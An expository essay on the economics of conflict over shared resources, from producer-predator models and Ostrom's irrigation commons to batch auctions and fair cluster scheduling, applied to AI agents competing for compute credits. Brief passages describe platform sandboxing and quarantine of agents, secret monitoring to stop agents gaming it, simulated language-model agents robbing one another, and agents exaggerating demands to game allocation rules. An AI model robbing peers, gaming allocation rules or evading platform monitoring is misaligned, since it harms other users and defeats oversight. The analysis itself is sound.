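Smaller amounts of common protection may not make claims any safer. With θ = 1 and no common protection, an owner who moves first spends 25 and keeps half the claim. If the platform supplies 10, the owner does best to cut private guarding to 15. The owner saves effort, but the attacker still spends 25 and takes half. Security starts to rise only when the platform's protection, ρ, passes 25, and full security takes 100, as much as the claim is worth. Spending that much makes sense only if the same protection covers many claims at once, as a single access check in a platform's software can.

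Konrad and Skaperdas also find that gangs may become more active when police protection increases. Grossman's reservation is that some claims seem perfectly secure where neither law nor custom protects them, so ρ cannot fully explain security.

### Stopping takers and punishing them

Guarding, whether private or common, makes goods harder to take. Catching and punishing predators leaves the goods as exposed as before but makes being a predator less attractive. Grossman mentions in a footnote that his model could include catching and punishing them.

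Suppose the enforcer catches a fraction q of predators and confiscates everything they took. A predator then expects to keep (1 − q)D, so deterrence requires G to be only slightly above (1 − q)θ. With θ = 1 and half of all predators caught, producers can spend a third of their resources on guarding instead of half, and each consumes about 0.67X instead of 0.5X. If the enforcer catches nine in ten, each consumes about 0.91X. These figures leave out the resources the enforcer needs to detect predators, which it must commit even when the threat deters everyone. Punishment can reduce the waste of guarding that would otherwise remain under a faithful enforcer, as long as detection uses fewer resources than the guarding it replaces.

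An enforcer that protects goods must know who holds which claim and control access to the goods, but it does not need to identify intruders. A storage server, for example, can block strangers by accepting only the owner's key.

An enforcer that punishes can act after the event, but it needs more information. It must notice that someone took something, distinguish this from permitted use, and trace it to a particular agent. It must also be able to impose a loss that the agent, or whoever controls the agent, wants to avoid. Punishment deters potential takers only if they expect beforehand to be caught and punished.

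### Platforms as enforcers

For AI agents, the nearest counterpart to Hobbes's common power is a platform that controls access to resources, keeps records and can suspend agents. Reid and colleagues consider a daily pool of credits, much like the one in the midnight rush, that a team of agents exhausts well before the refill. An organisation that programs its own agents to hold back just leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared framework has to enforce the limits, because voluntary restraint will not survive repeated competition.

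*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes technical systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes in more detail what a marketplace for agents would need. To protect resources, the market would limit which services each agent may call and which data it may read according to its registered role. To make punishment possible, it would bind each agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner and record transactions in an append-only log. An agent that broke the rules could lose its credentials. Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found their conduct malicious or negligent.

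The identity requirement matters most for punishment, because suspending an agent has little effect if its owner can register it again under a new name a minute later. Even then, the owner can still lose the bond. Records have limits too. When organisations sign their own logs, as Reid and colleagues recommend, the signature commits them to the record but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

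The speed of AI systems favours protection over punishment. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that guardrails must be set up in advance, because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often cannot supervise them in real time. Some platform tools already work this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which an agent runs in a closed environment, or sandbox, with no network access of its own, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox handles every connection it opens. It also describes monitoring that can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. Suspension can also be automatic, as in the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), where a banned agent gets no further turns.

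Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring so that agents cannot game it, and Reid and colleagues want to hide the thresholds that trigger automatic slowdowns. But deterrence works only on agents that expect to fail or be punished. Secrecy and deterrence are compatible if a platform publishes its rules and penalties and keeps only its detection methods secret.

Language-model agents can also end up with a common authority that nobody appointed. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), simulated agents with scarce resources began by robbing and resisting one another, and in all four runs the others eventually came to obey one agent. They submitted during robberies, so the process was closer to what Hobbes called a commonwealth by acquisition, in which people submit to a conqueror, than to a founding agreement. These results are weak evidence about current agents, because they come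 from only four runs with models from 2024, in a simulation built to test Hobbes's theory. They also give no reason to expect that the dominant agent would enforce rules faithfully.

### What the model assumes

The producer-predator model makes deterrence look easier than it is. Because everyone in the model is identical, everyone stops preying at the same level of guarding. Suppose instead that θ = 0.25 and a small minority can produce only half as much as other people. They earn half as much from honest work, so deterring them takes twice the guarding, and ordinary producers' consumption falls from 0.80X to 0.67X. If there are only five of these people for every hundred producers, the producers are better off letting them steal, which leaves producers with about 0.76X. Grossman notes that when people have unequal resources, the state may choose not to deter everyone.

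Collecting taxes and running the enforcer use no resources in the model. If they used a fraction a of everyone's resources, people would still gain from having an enforcer as long as a was below θ/(1 + θ), the share of the population that would otherwise prey. This limit is 50% at θ = 1 but about 9% at θ = 0.1, where an enforcer that used a tenth of all resources would leave people slightly worse off than having none.

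Grossman also assumes that the enforcer always keeps its promises. It continues to compel people to guard after the last predator has gone, when a shortsighted enforcer would stop to save money. It also never uses its power for its own benefit, an assumption Grossman drops later in the paper.

Grossman's argument also depends heavily on his definition of anarchy, which excludes informal social controls as well as the state. The alternative to an enforcer is therefore a population in which each producer, or at most a small group, decides alone. The model shows that binding collective choices can greatly benefit such people, but Grossman, following Hobbes, assumes rather than shows that only a state or a platform can make choices binding.

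## The case for agreed shares and norms

People who share a resource can sometimes limit appropriation themselves by agreeing on each person's share and refusing to give more to whoever is stronger. For example, farmers on a canal may take water in a fixed order, so that a farmer gains nothing by bringing armed friends to the sluice. This works only if strength brings little or no extra share and the farmers have a reason to respect the order without a ruler forcing them to.

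### Dividing without rewarding strength

Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, modelled two sides with a total income of Y. Courts, police or treaties protect a fraction σ of it, called the secure share. Each side first decides how much to spend on arms, g, and then whether to fight over the remaining (1 − σ)Y or settle. If either side chooses to fight, only a fraction φ of the contested income survives, and the winner takes all that survives. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms.

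If both sides settle, side A receives this fraction of the contested income:

β · g_A/(g_A + g_B) + (1 − β)/2.

The division rule, β, measures how closely the split of income follows relative strength. At β = 1, a side with three quarters of the arms gets three quarters of the income. At β = 0, each side gets half, whatever arms it holds. Skaperdas and Vaidya, who restate the model, call this extreme a "cross-my-heart" society, a term they borrow from the economist Thomas Schelling.

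The second term of the formula is the same however much a side arms. Each side therefore arms as if it were in the basic contest with a prize of β(1 − σ)Y. In that contest each side spends a quarter of the prize, so

g = β(1 − σ)Y/4.

The table shows what this means when Y is 100 and each side holds half of any secure income.

| Secure share (σ) | Division rule (β) | Arming per side | Income per side after arming |
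|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 46 |

A law that secures 60% of income cuts arming from 25 to 10, and so does a norm that lowers β to 0.4. Law and norms can therefore substitute for each other, and two societies can be equally peaceful while spending very different amounts on arms.

Because norms and law are substitutes, each saves less where the other is strong. The same law that saves each side 15 when β is 1 saves only 6 when β is 0.4. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that strong norms weaken the incentive to invest in courts and police. At β = 0 the two sides would invest nothing in courts and police, so they would have little protection if the norm later eroded. Even at higher values of β they invest too little, for the same reason that voluntary groups contribute too little to common protection.

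Garfinkel and colleagues do not explain where β comes from. They suggest that a history of peace may lower it, and that norms can spread from one society to another. One of their examples is the border between France and Germany. The two armies repeatedly confronted each other there in the four decades before the First World War, and people now cross it without checks. The example does not show how much of this change was due to norms alone, because the two countries were also building common institutions, starting with those for coal and steel.

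### Why an equal split can fail

In this model, an equal split with no arms wastes nothing, but it is often unstable. Suppose that total income is 100, σ = 0, β = 0 and φ = 0.8, so that a fight destroys a fifth of the income. Neither side arms, and each expects 50. If one side then acquires a few weapons and attacks, it is certain to win, because the other side has none. It takes 80, so it gains by breaking the agreement. If fighting destroyed 60% of the income, the attacker would get only 40 and would rather settle. An unarmed equal split is stable only if φ is at most 1/2.

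Rewarding strength a little can prevent a surprise attack. When β is above zero, both sides hold some arms to improve their bargaining position, and those arms also make an attack harder to win. The figures below are for φ = 0.8.

| Division rule (β) | Arming per side | Income from settling | Best income from arming more and attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | just under 80 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 54 |
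| 0.2 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 | 33 |

At β = 0.2, an attacker facing 5 units of arms does best to hold 15. It wins 80 three times in four, which is worth 60, and after paying for the arms it has 45, exactly what it would have had by settling. Below 0.2, attacking pays. The general condition for a peaceful settlement when φ exceeds 1/2 is

β ≥ 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)).

The lowest workable β is 0.02 when φ is 0.6, 0.4 when φ is 0.9, and 0.8 when φ is 0.99. In the last case, each side has to spend 20 out of a total of 100 to keep the peace. The midnight pool of computing credits is close to this case because credits lose almost nothing when they change hands, so two agents who met only once could save little by promising to share.

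The condition for a stable equal split does not depend on the secure share, because a side keeps its secure income whether it fights or settles. Law therefore reduces the amount at stake without making the equal split any more stable. With σ = 0.6 and φ = 0.8, a side that cheated would take 32 instead of its fair share of 20.

That result depends on how the model treats security. In *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2021), each side produces its own output and keeps all of it in peacetime, and greater security does make unarmed peace more likely. Unarmed peace is still impossible in this model if war destroys nothing. Resources must also be fairly even, because the poorer side has more to gain from attacking. In the simpler model, the side with the smaller share likewise has more to gain. If an agreement gives it 30% of the income, it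 gains by attacking whenever more than 30% of the income would survive.

Some countries live in peace without an army. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have none, including Costa Rica and Iceland. Seven of them have treaties under which another country protects them, so they are not examples of restraint without an enforcer.

Even when β is high enough, peace is only one possible outcome. Either side can start a fight alone, so a side that expects an attack gains nothing by choosing to settle. An agreed division therefore works only if each side expects the other to stick to it.

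### Repeated dealings

Cheating goes unpunished in the model because the two sides meet only once. Suppose instead that they share 100 repeatedly, and that another round follows each one with probability δ. They split the 100 equally and hold no arms as long as neither has ever cheated. If either cheats, they arm and fight in every later round.

With φ = 0.8, each side in a fight puts 20 into arms and gets back 40 on average, leaving 20 per round. A side that cheats takes 80 instead of 50 once, then gets 20 instead of 50 in every later round, so it gains 30 now and loses 30 each time they meet again. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. An equal split can therefore hold between two parties who will probably meet again, even if it would fail between strangers.

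Game theorists have proved many general versions of this argument, known as folk theorems. These typically show that when the future matters enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium (Benoît and Krishna, 1996, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*). Both restraint and endless fighting are therefore possible, and the theory does not predict which will occur. People do seem to respond to the prospect of meeting again. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They cheated significantly less when further rounds were more likely.

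### When a longer future increases arming

The repeated-game argument depends on the victim still being able to retaliate. If winning now also makes a side stronger later, caring more about the future can increase arming. Suppose that in the basic contest the winner gets 100 now and an advantage worth 60 in the next round. Agents who ignore the future treat the prize as 100 and spend 25 each on arms. If they value the next round as much as this one, the prize is effectively 160 and they spend 40 each.

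*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict over time. In the model, the waste from conflict grew with the weight that agents placed on the future, their initial resources, the potential growth of those resources and the effectiveness of conflict. The agents had no option to settle, so the model could not show whether they would choose to.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, added a choice between settling and fighting. In the laboratory version, two players compete for 100 points each round, and each spends 30 on arms. If they settle, each gets half the prize and nets 20. If either chooses to fight, the fight destroys 30 points, and each player nets 5 on average in that round. But the winner then collects the full 100 in every later round without spending on arms, and the loser gets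 nothing.

A player who fights loses 15 on average in the first round. In each later round, a player who fought can expect 50 (an even chance of 100), which is 30 more than the 20 a player who settled would get. The loss is therefore recovered if the expected number of further rounds is one half, which corresponds to a continuation probability of 1/3. Players should fight only if the probability is higher than that, and otherwise settle.

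McBride and Skaperdas tested this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The students chose to fight far more often at 0.5 and 0.75 than at 0, though results at the two higher probabilities were similar overall. Under the experiment's rules, a loser could never recover and the cost of arms was fixed. Each pair also chose only once, so nobody could build trust or punish a cheat.

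The effect of a longer horizon depends on whether winning today gives an agent an advantage tomorrow. If the pool of credits refills each night and yesterday's loser can compete as well as before, the threat of retaliation can support sharing. If an agent can use tonight's credits to lock others out of tomorrow's pool, a longer horizon gives it more reason to fight tonight. McBride and Skaperdas add that when sharing and fighting are both equilibria, the fighting equilibrium is simpler for the parties to follow.

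### Users who write their own rules

In all these models, the parties play a game whose rules they cannot change. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom considered this assumption the main mistake in the usual argument for an enforcer. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin had described how herders on an open pasture keep adding animals until they ruin it, because each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Later writers concluded that only a powerful government could prevent such a "tragedy of the commons".

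In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes another solution to overgrazing. Two herders would each earn 10 by limiting their herds and nothing if both overgraze. They negotiate a contract and hire someone to enforce it. Both gain as long as each pays less than 10 for this service, and either can veto terms that rest on bad information. The herders know how much grass there is and can see each other's animals. A distant official has to hire inspectors to learn this, and may fine the wrong herder.

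Skaperdas's objection to hired guards applies here too, since an enforcer whom no court can hold to a contract may demand more than was agreed. Ostrom admits that a hired enforcer may fail to act after promising to, and that herders may misjudge how many animals the pasture can support or neglect to watch each other. She answers mainly with field evidence that in many lasting systems, the users do much of the monitoring and hold their guards accountable.

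Ostrom first looked for specific rules that reliably kept a shared resource productive. Cox (2024) recounts that she tried hard, found none, and turned instead to broader features that the lasting systems had in common. She proposed eight, which she called design principles. The list in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* starts with clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it. What users receive should suit local conditions and reflect the labour, materials or money they put in. Most users should have a say in changing the rules. Monitors should be users themselves or answer to users, and penalties should depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The other principles are quick, low-cost ways to settle disputes, freedom to organise without outside interference, and several layers of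 organisation where the system is large.

### Water in Valencia and Castellón

Irrigation on the dry eastern coast of Spain follows most of these principles. Around Valencia, the right to water belongs to particular plots of land, which settles who may take any. In a moderate shortage, the farms on a canal take water in a fixed order from the head of the canal to the tail. Each farmer may take as much as the crops need, provided none is wasted, but a farmer who is not ready at the gate has to wait for the next rotation. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first.

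This order makes monitoring easy. The next farmer in line is waiting near the canal and has every reason to notice if the one ahead wastes water. Guards called ditch-riders patrol the canals, and the farmers who pay these guards also watch them. An elected official, the syndic, supervises the guards and can lose the job for unfairness. Anyone can bring a complaint to a water court, which meets every week in front of other farmers. The procedure works the same way in nearby Murcia, and Ostrom quotes a description of it there as "oral, public, summary, and cheap".

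Nearby Castellón had a very similar system. Its books of fines survive for two years and record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others harmed neighbours, for example by flooding a road. Two thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once that year.

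The fines were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much more. They varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Such sums could hardly have outweighed the value of water to a farmer whose crops were dying. Ostrom argues that harshly punishing someone who normally obeys but breaks the rules once in desperation would have caused lasting resentment. A small fine still embarrassed the offender in public, and frequent encounters with guards reminded everyone that someone was watching. About a third of the farmers would have had such an encounter in a given year.

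Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households, with a rotation every two weeks, had some 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water. There were about 200 recorded thefts a year, or fewer than 1 per 100 opportunities. Even if the guards had missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 in 100. The rate is low partly because she counts every turn as an opportunity, even in weeks when a farmer needed no extra water. There was one recorded theft a year for every five households.

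The records also lack a comparison with a similar canal that had no guards, so they cannot show how much theft the guards prevented. Ostrom suspects that farmers needed this much enforcement to resist a constant temptation to steal. Castellón kept enforcement alongside agreed shares, which made it easier because everyone knew whose turn it was. The farmers trusted the enforcement because they controlled it.

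### Large groups, strangers and outsiders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless someone coerces them or gives them a special incentive. The σ, β, φ model also suggests that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Garfinkel and colleagues note that as the number of parties rises, total arming increases and an equal split becomes harder to sustain. If N unarmed parties share equally and one of them can seize everything, attacking pays once φ, the share of income that survives a fight, exceeds 1/N. With 16 parties, a fight would have to destroy at least fifteen sixteenths of the income to deter an attack.

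In *Reflections on the commons*, Ostrom partly replies by pointing out that Olson left open what groups of intermediate size would do, and that he defined them by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by a head count. Users can make actions more noticeable with rules such as a fixed order of turns. They can also divide a large group into smaller ones. For example, the 13,300 farms in Murcia's irrigated area belong to about 30 separate communities, which send their syndics to a general assembly. A monthly draw decides which syndics and inspectors sit on the water court.

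The fishermen of Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, found another way to expose cheating. In the early 1970s, about 100 of them were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots each September for a list of named sites. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, while the fish migrate west, and then moves west as the fish return east. This rotation gives every boat an equal chance at the fish. A crew that takes a good site out of turn is caught by the crew whose turn it is, and Ostrom reports that the fishermen have easily settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

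Such a lottery needs little enforcement where the sites are similar. Kaivanto (2018) shows that when yields differ only slightly, each fisherman does best by working his assigned site as long as the others work theirs. Larger differences create more temptation to take someone else's site, and then it matters that the rightful user is there to object.

Strangers are harder to deal with because, as Van Lange and Klapwijk observe in *How the shadow of the future might promote cooperation*, they typically have no history with each other and don't expect to deal with each other again. Ostrom's first principle mostly avoids the problem by keeping strangers out. In Alanya, a newcomer has to learn the names and positions of the fishing sites from people who already fish there. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that a small society whose members can punish one another over time may sustain a low β, but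 they do not think norms alone can support modern markets, where people who will never meet again trade land and financial assets.

Even neighbours have less reason to show restraint if they expect to leave soon. In the repeated example, a side that put the chance of another round at 40% would gain by cheating. Attaching water rights to land helps, because a farmer cannot easily take the water and move on. Users without such ties need penalties that take effect immediately.

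Ostrom acknowledges that users sometimes fail, either because they cannot communicate or develop trust, or because powerful members profit from the existing disorder and block any change. She thinks such groups may need outside help, but outsiders can also destroy arrangements that work. When governments nationalised village forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, she writes, they often lacked the foresters to enforce their regulations, and forests that villagers had managed with some restraint became open to everyone.

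Ostrom's evidence shows that self-government can last, but not how often it does, because she chose many of her cases for their long survival. Acheson (2011) notes that she also studied failures, among them fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (SES Library, 2025) reports that even the Alanya lottery has no legal force, and that the cooperative running it covers only half of the fishermen and lacks the money and authority to bring in the rest. A fisherman who breaks the rotation risks his neighbours' anger, sometimes threats of violence, and exclusion from later draws. The fishermen also leave a copy of each year's list with the mayor and the local police, who are unlikely to enforce it, but Ostrom thought their acceptance made the system more legitimate.

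## The case for changing how resources are allocated

A draw assigns the fishing sites at Alanya, so boats do not race for the best ones. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, applies the same idea more widely. Its practitioners take self-interest as given and look for rules under which it does little damage. They would change a rule that rewards grabbing before trying to police the people who grab.

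The company gives out the 100 credits in its midnight pool first come, first served, so an agent that asks a millisecond before its rival can take them all. The company could instead collect requests until five past midnight and divide the credits by a rule that ignores arrival times. Agents would then gain nothing by checking the pool every second, and the company would not need to detect or punish agents that did so.

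### How much a small lead is worth

In the basic contest, shares are proportional to effort. A more general formula raises each side's effort to a power m, so that agent 1's share is

g₁^m/(g₁^m + g₂^m).

The power m is the decisiveness of the contest. It measures how strongly a small lead in effort changes the outcome. When two rivals are level, an extra 1% of effort raises an agent's share by about m/4 of a percentage point. With a prize of V, that is worth mV/400, and it costs g/100. Each agent therefore stops at

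g = mV/4.

For a prize of 100 credits, this gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Share with 10% more effort than the rival | Share with twice the rival's effort | Effort per agent | Net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal division) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 53.5% | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 80% | 50 | 0 |

At m = 0.2, an agent that puts in twice its rival's effort gets only 3.5 more credits than if it had matched the rival, so neither agent tries hard. With 16 agents, the total waste falls from 94 credits at m = 1 to 19 at m = 0.2. Under "first come, first served", the opposite extreme, the smallest lead wins everything. In the standard model of that case, two identical rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

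A company can also lower the return to effort by dividing 80 credits equally and letting the agents compete only for the other 20, in proportion to effort. Each agent again spends 5, as under a division rule of β = 0.2, but the company sets the rule, so the agents do not have to agree on it. The company also holds the credits until it divides them, so neither agent can upset the split by attacking first, which was possible in the settlement model. After the company hands out the credits, they need protection like any other claim.

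Equal division also has a drawback, since it gives 50 credits to an agent with nothing to run even if the other agent has urgent work. In a contest, the agent with urgent work would at least try harder. Much of mechanism design is a search for less wasteful ways to find out who needs what.

### Races between trading systems

Most stock exchanges use a continuous limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that the exchange updates one message at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and public news then raises the share's value to £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while several rivals send messages to buy. All of them saw the news at the same moment, but the exchange has to process one message first. If it processes a rival's message first, the rival gains 5p and the firm loses 5p. Traders call this latency arbitrage,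 or sniping.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of the market causes races for trading speed. Firms pay for microwave links and for space beside the exchange's computers to be slightly faster than one another. A firm that posts offers risks having a faster firm trade against its outdated prices before it can update them. To cover that risk, it leaves a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, and investors pay the difference.

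Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they show only the winners when traders race to act on the same quote. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in 2015, which include the failed attempts. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82% of the races.

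The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Cost here is the gap between the price investors pay or receive and the middle of the market. They put the total prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is harder to establish how much of that prize the firms spend on speed, because they keep this spending private.

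### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange treats all orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, as simultaneous. At the end of the interval, it executes every trade at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the example, the firm with the outdated offer now usually has time to cancel it. If it fails to, its rivals all bid in the same auction. Each would rather pay £10.04 than lose the share, so their bids push the price close to £10.05 and leave almost no profit. Speed still matters for news that breaks just before the interval closes, but a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals can exploit this only if the news arrives within a single 10-microsecond window, a ten-thousandth of the interval.

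Some in the industry denied that there was much to fix. In 2016 Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London data show that races are common, contrary to his claim. But Aquilina and colleagues agree that the charge is too small for households to worry about, which gives his view some support.

Delay is a more serious objection. No trade can happen between auctions, so no new transaction price can appear until the next one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that when Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for large ones. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.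 The switch provides little evidence about batches of a tenth of a second, the example Budish and colleagues give, because Taiwan's batches, shortened to 5 seconds by 2014, were still fifty times as long.

Aldridge also reports a simulation in which a conventional exchange yielded 52% more welfare than batch auctions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) attributes the disadvantages of batching mainly to forced waiting and to traders' uncertainty about whether their orders will go through. Aldridge's firm is developing a rival design. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites two other models that favour batching, as Budish and colleagues do, and one of them finds a further gain from pooling orders. With a batch every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which matters to few investors.

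European exchanges have adopted batching alongside continuous trading. FESE (2019), the federation of European exchanges, put periodic auctions at only about 2% of the market. According to the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (SMSG), which advises the EU's markets regulator, batch auctions grew from 3.1% of EU share trading in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, while continuous trading on public order books fell from 54.4% to 44.6%. SMSG (2026) warns that calmer markets may explain part of the shift, since traders tend to prefer continuous markets in turbulent times. It also thinks batch auctions may have attracted investors because the exchange ends each batch at a random moment, which removes the advantage of speed. The regulator, ESMA (2026), reports the same decline in continuous trading.

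This growth does not show that batch auctions could replace continuous markets, because auctions that take their prices from those markets depend on them. Aldridge cites an earlier review in which the regulator found that traders had tied 99.9% of orders in European periodic auctions to prices set elsewhere.

Where no such rule applies, races continue. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines a kind of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges that consists of two linked operations in quick succession. On Binance, a large exchange, the time between the two was at first most often 70 to 80 milliseconds. In the last few months of the data, almost all the volume came from operations within 10 milliseconds of each other. The paper suggests that growing competition shortened the gap, which fits its finding that profits per attempt were falling.

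A platform that handles requests from AI agents could also use batches. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) notes that fixed windows reduce the rewards for good timing but make every participant wait, and that they may work badly when some participants have much longer delays than others. A five-minute wait hardly matters for credits that arrive once a night, but it would be a poor rule for agents that need a decision within a second.

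### Selling the right to go first

A platform can also keep the race to be first and charge for a head start. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handled transactions in order of arrival. Random delays made a fast connection less useful, so traders sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. They paid fees for the copies that failed.

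Arbitrum then introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start of 200 milliseconds for a minute at a time. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less would not reduce the price a winner pays, so bidders have no reason to bid below what the head start is worth to them. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) compared Arbitrum with similar networks before and after the change and found that duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose.

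An auction payment transfers money from the bidder to the platform, whereas spending on a faster cable uses up labour and materials. The difference is smaller on Arbitrum, where the fees for failed copies of transactions also went to the platform. The saving came mainly from network capacity that the copies no longer used. The auction did not help everyone, because traders without the head start failed more often when they competed for an opportunity.

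### Sharing processors and memory

Users of shared computers often compete by exaggerating what they need. Suppose two agents each need 60 credits and the company divides 100 in proportion to their requests. If both are honest, each gets 50. If one asks for 120 while the other still asks for 60, the first gets 67. Both have the same reason to exaggerate, and because asking for more takes no extra effort, nothing limits their claims.

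With a single resource, the company can solve this by guaranteeing each agent an equal share and giving whatever an agent does not request to the others. An agent that asks for more than its share then cannot take anything from an agent that needs its own. The problem is harder when jobs need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes how users had gamed real systems. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so some users added infinite loops to their programs to keep the machines busy. On a Yahoo cluster that limited two stages of a job separately, one user disguised work from the crowded stage as work from the other.

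The proposed remedy, dominant resource fairness, gives all users the same fraction of their dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible. A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks need the largest share of, relative to the total supply. For example, suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. Under dominant resource fairness, A runs 3 tasks using 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B runs 2 tasks using 6 of the 9 processors, so each gets two thirds of their dominant resource.

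An alternative is a market in which both users get equal budgets and prices adjust until demand matches supply. The table, which allows fractions of a task, compares what happens when B exaggerates its need for memory.

| Rule | Memory B claims per task | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market with equal budgets | 1 GB (true) | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Market with equal budgets | 2 GB | 3.6 | 1.8 |
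| Dominant resource fairness | 1 GB (true) | 3 | 2 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 2 GB | 3 | 2 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 6 GB | 2.25 | 1.5 |

In the market, B gets more processors by lying. Under dominant resource fairness, a small lie gets B memory it cannot use, and a large lie makes B reach its permitted share sooner, so it runs fewer tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that no user can gain by misreporting what its tasks need, and that every user does at least as well as with a fixed equal slice of the cluster, which would let A run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

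The proof assumes that tasks need resources in fixed proportions and that users want to run as many tasks as possible. The rule does not account for the value of those tasks, so an agent with a long queue of pointless jobs gets the same dominant share as one with an equally long queue of urgent jobs.

### Contracts and negotiated access

Agents can also sign a contract that puts a price on harm. Suppose one agent would gain 10 by cancelling another's job, and the other would lose 30. If their contract requires an agent that cancels a job to pay the other 30, the first agent would lose 20 overall by cancelling. If its work is urgent and worth 50, it can cancel the job, pay 30 and still gain 20, while the other agent is no worse off. A ban on cancelling jobs would have prevented this useful transfer too.

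In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents that learn by trial and error make binding contracts. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward in stated circumstances, and it binds them all if the others accept. In a game where agents harvest apples that grow back, for example, an agent that picked from a sparse patch had to compensate the others. The software made the transfers automatically, so no agent could take the apples and then refuse to compensate the others. The paper proves that if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward. In the experiments, contracts raised the agents' total reward.

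Language-model agents can negotiate such terms in words. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, had two agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargain over shared diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to save money by running the generators and discharging the batteries, while the other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an outage. The researchers tested direct bargaining, a mediator agent and a fixed formula.

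Over 20 trials, the three methods produced similar average settlements, with little diesel use and modest battery discharging. The settlements differed from the midpoint between the opening positions because the agent that wanted to save money gave way on diesel, which mattered less to it than the batteries. In one trial examined in detail, direct bargaining took 5 rounds and mediation took 9, while the formula had not produced agreement after 10 rounds and imposed its own compromise.

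The formula gives more weight to an agent that moves from its opening position towards the compromise. An agent could therefore gain weight by opening with an exaggerated demand and then retreating, much as a user might overstate its need for memory. The trials did not test for this.

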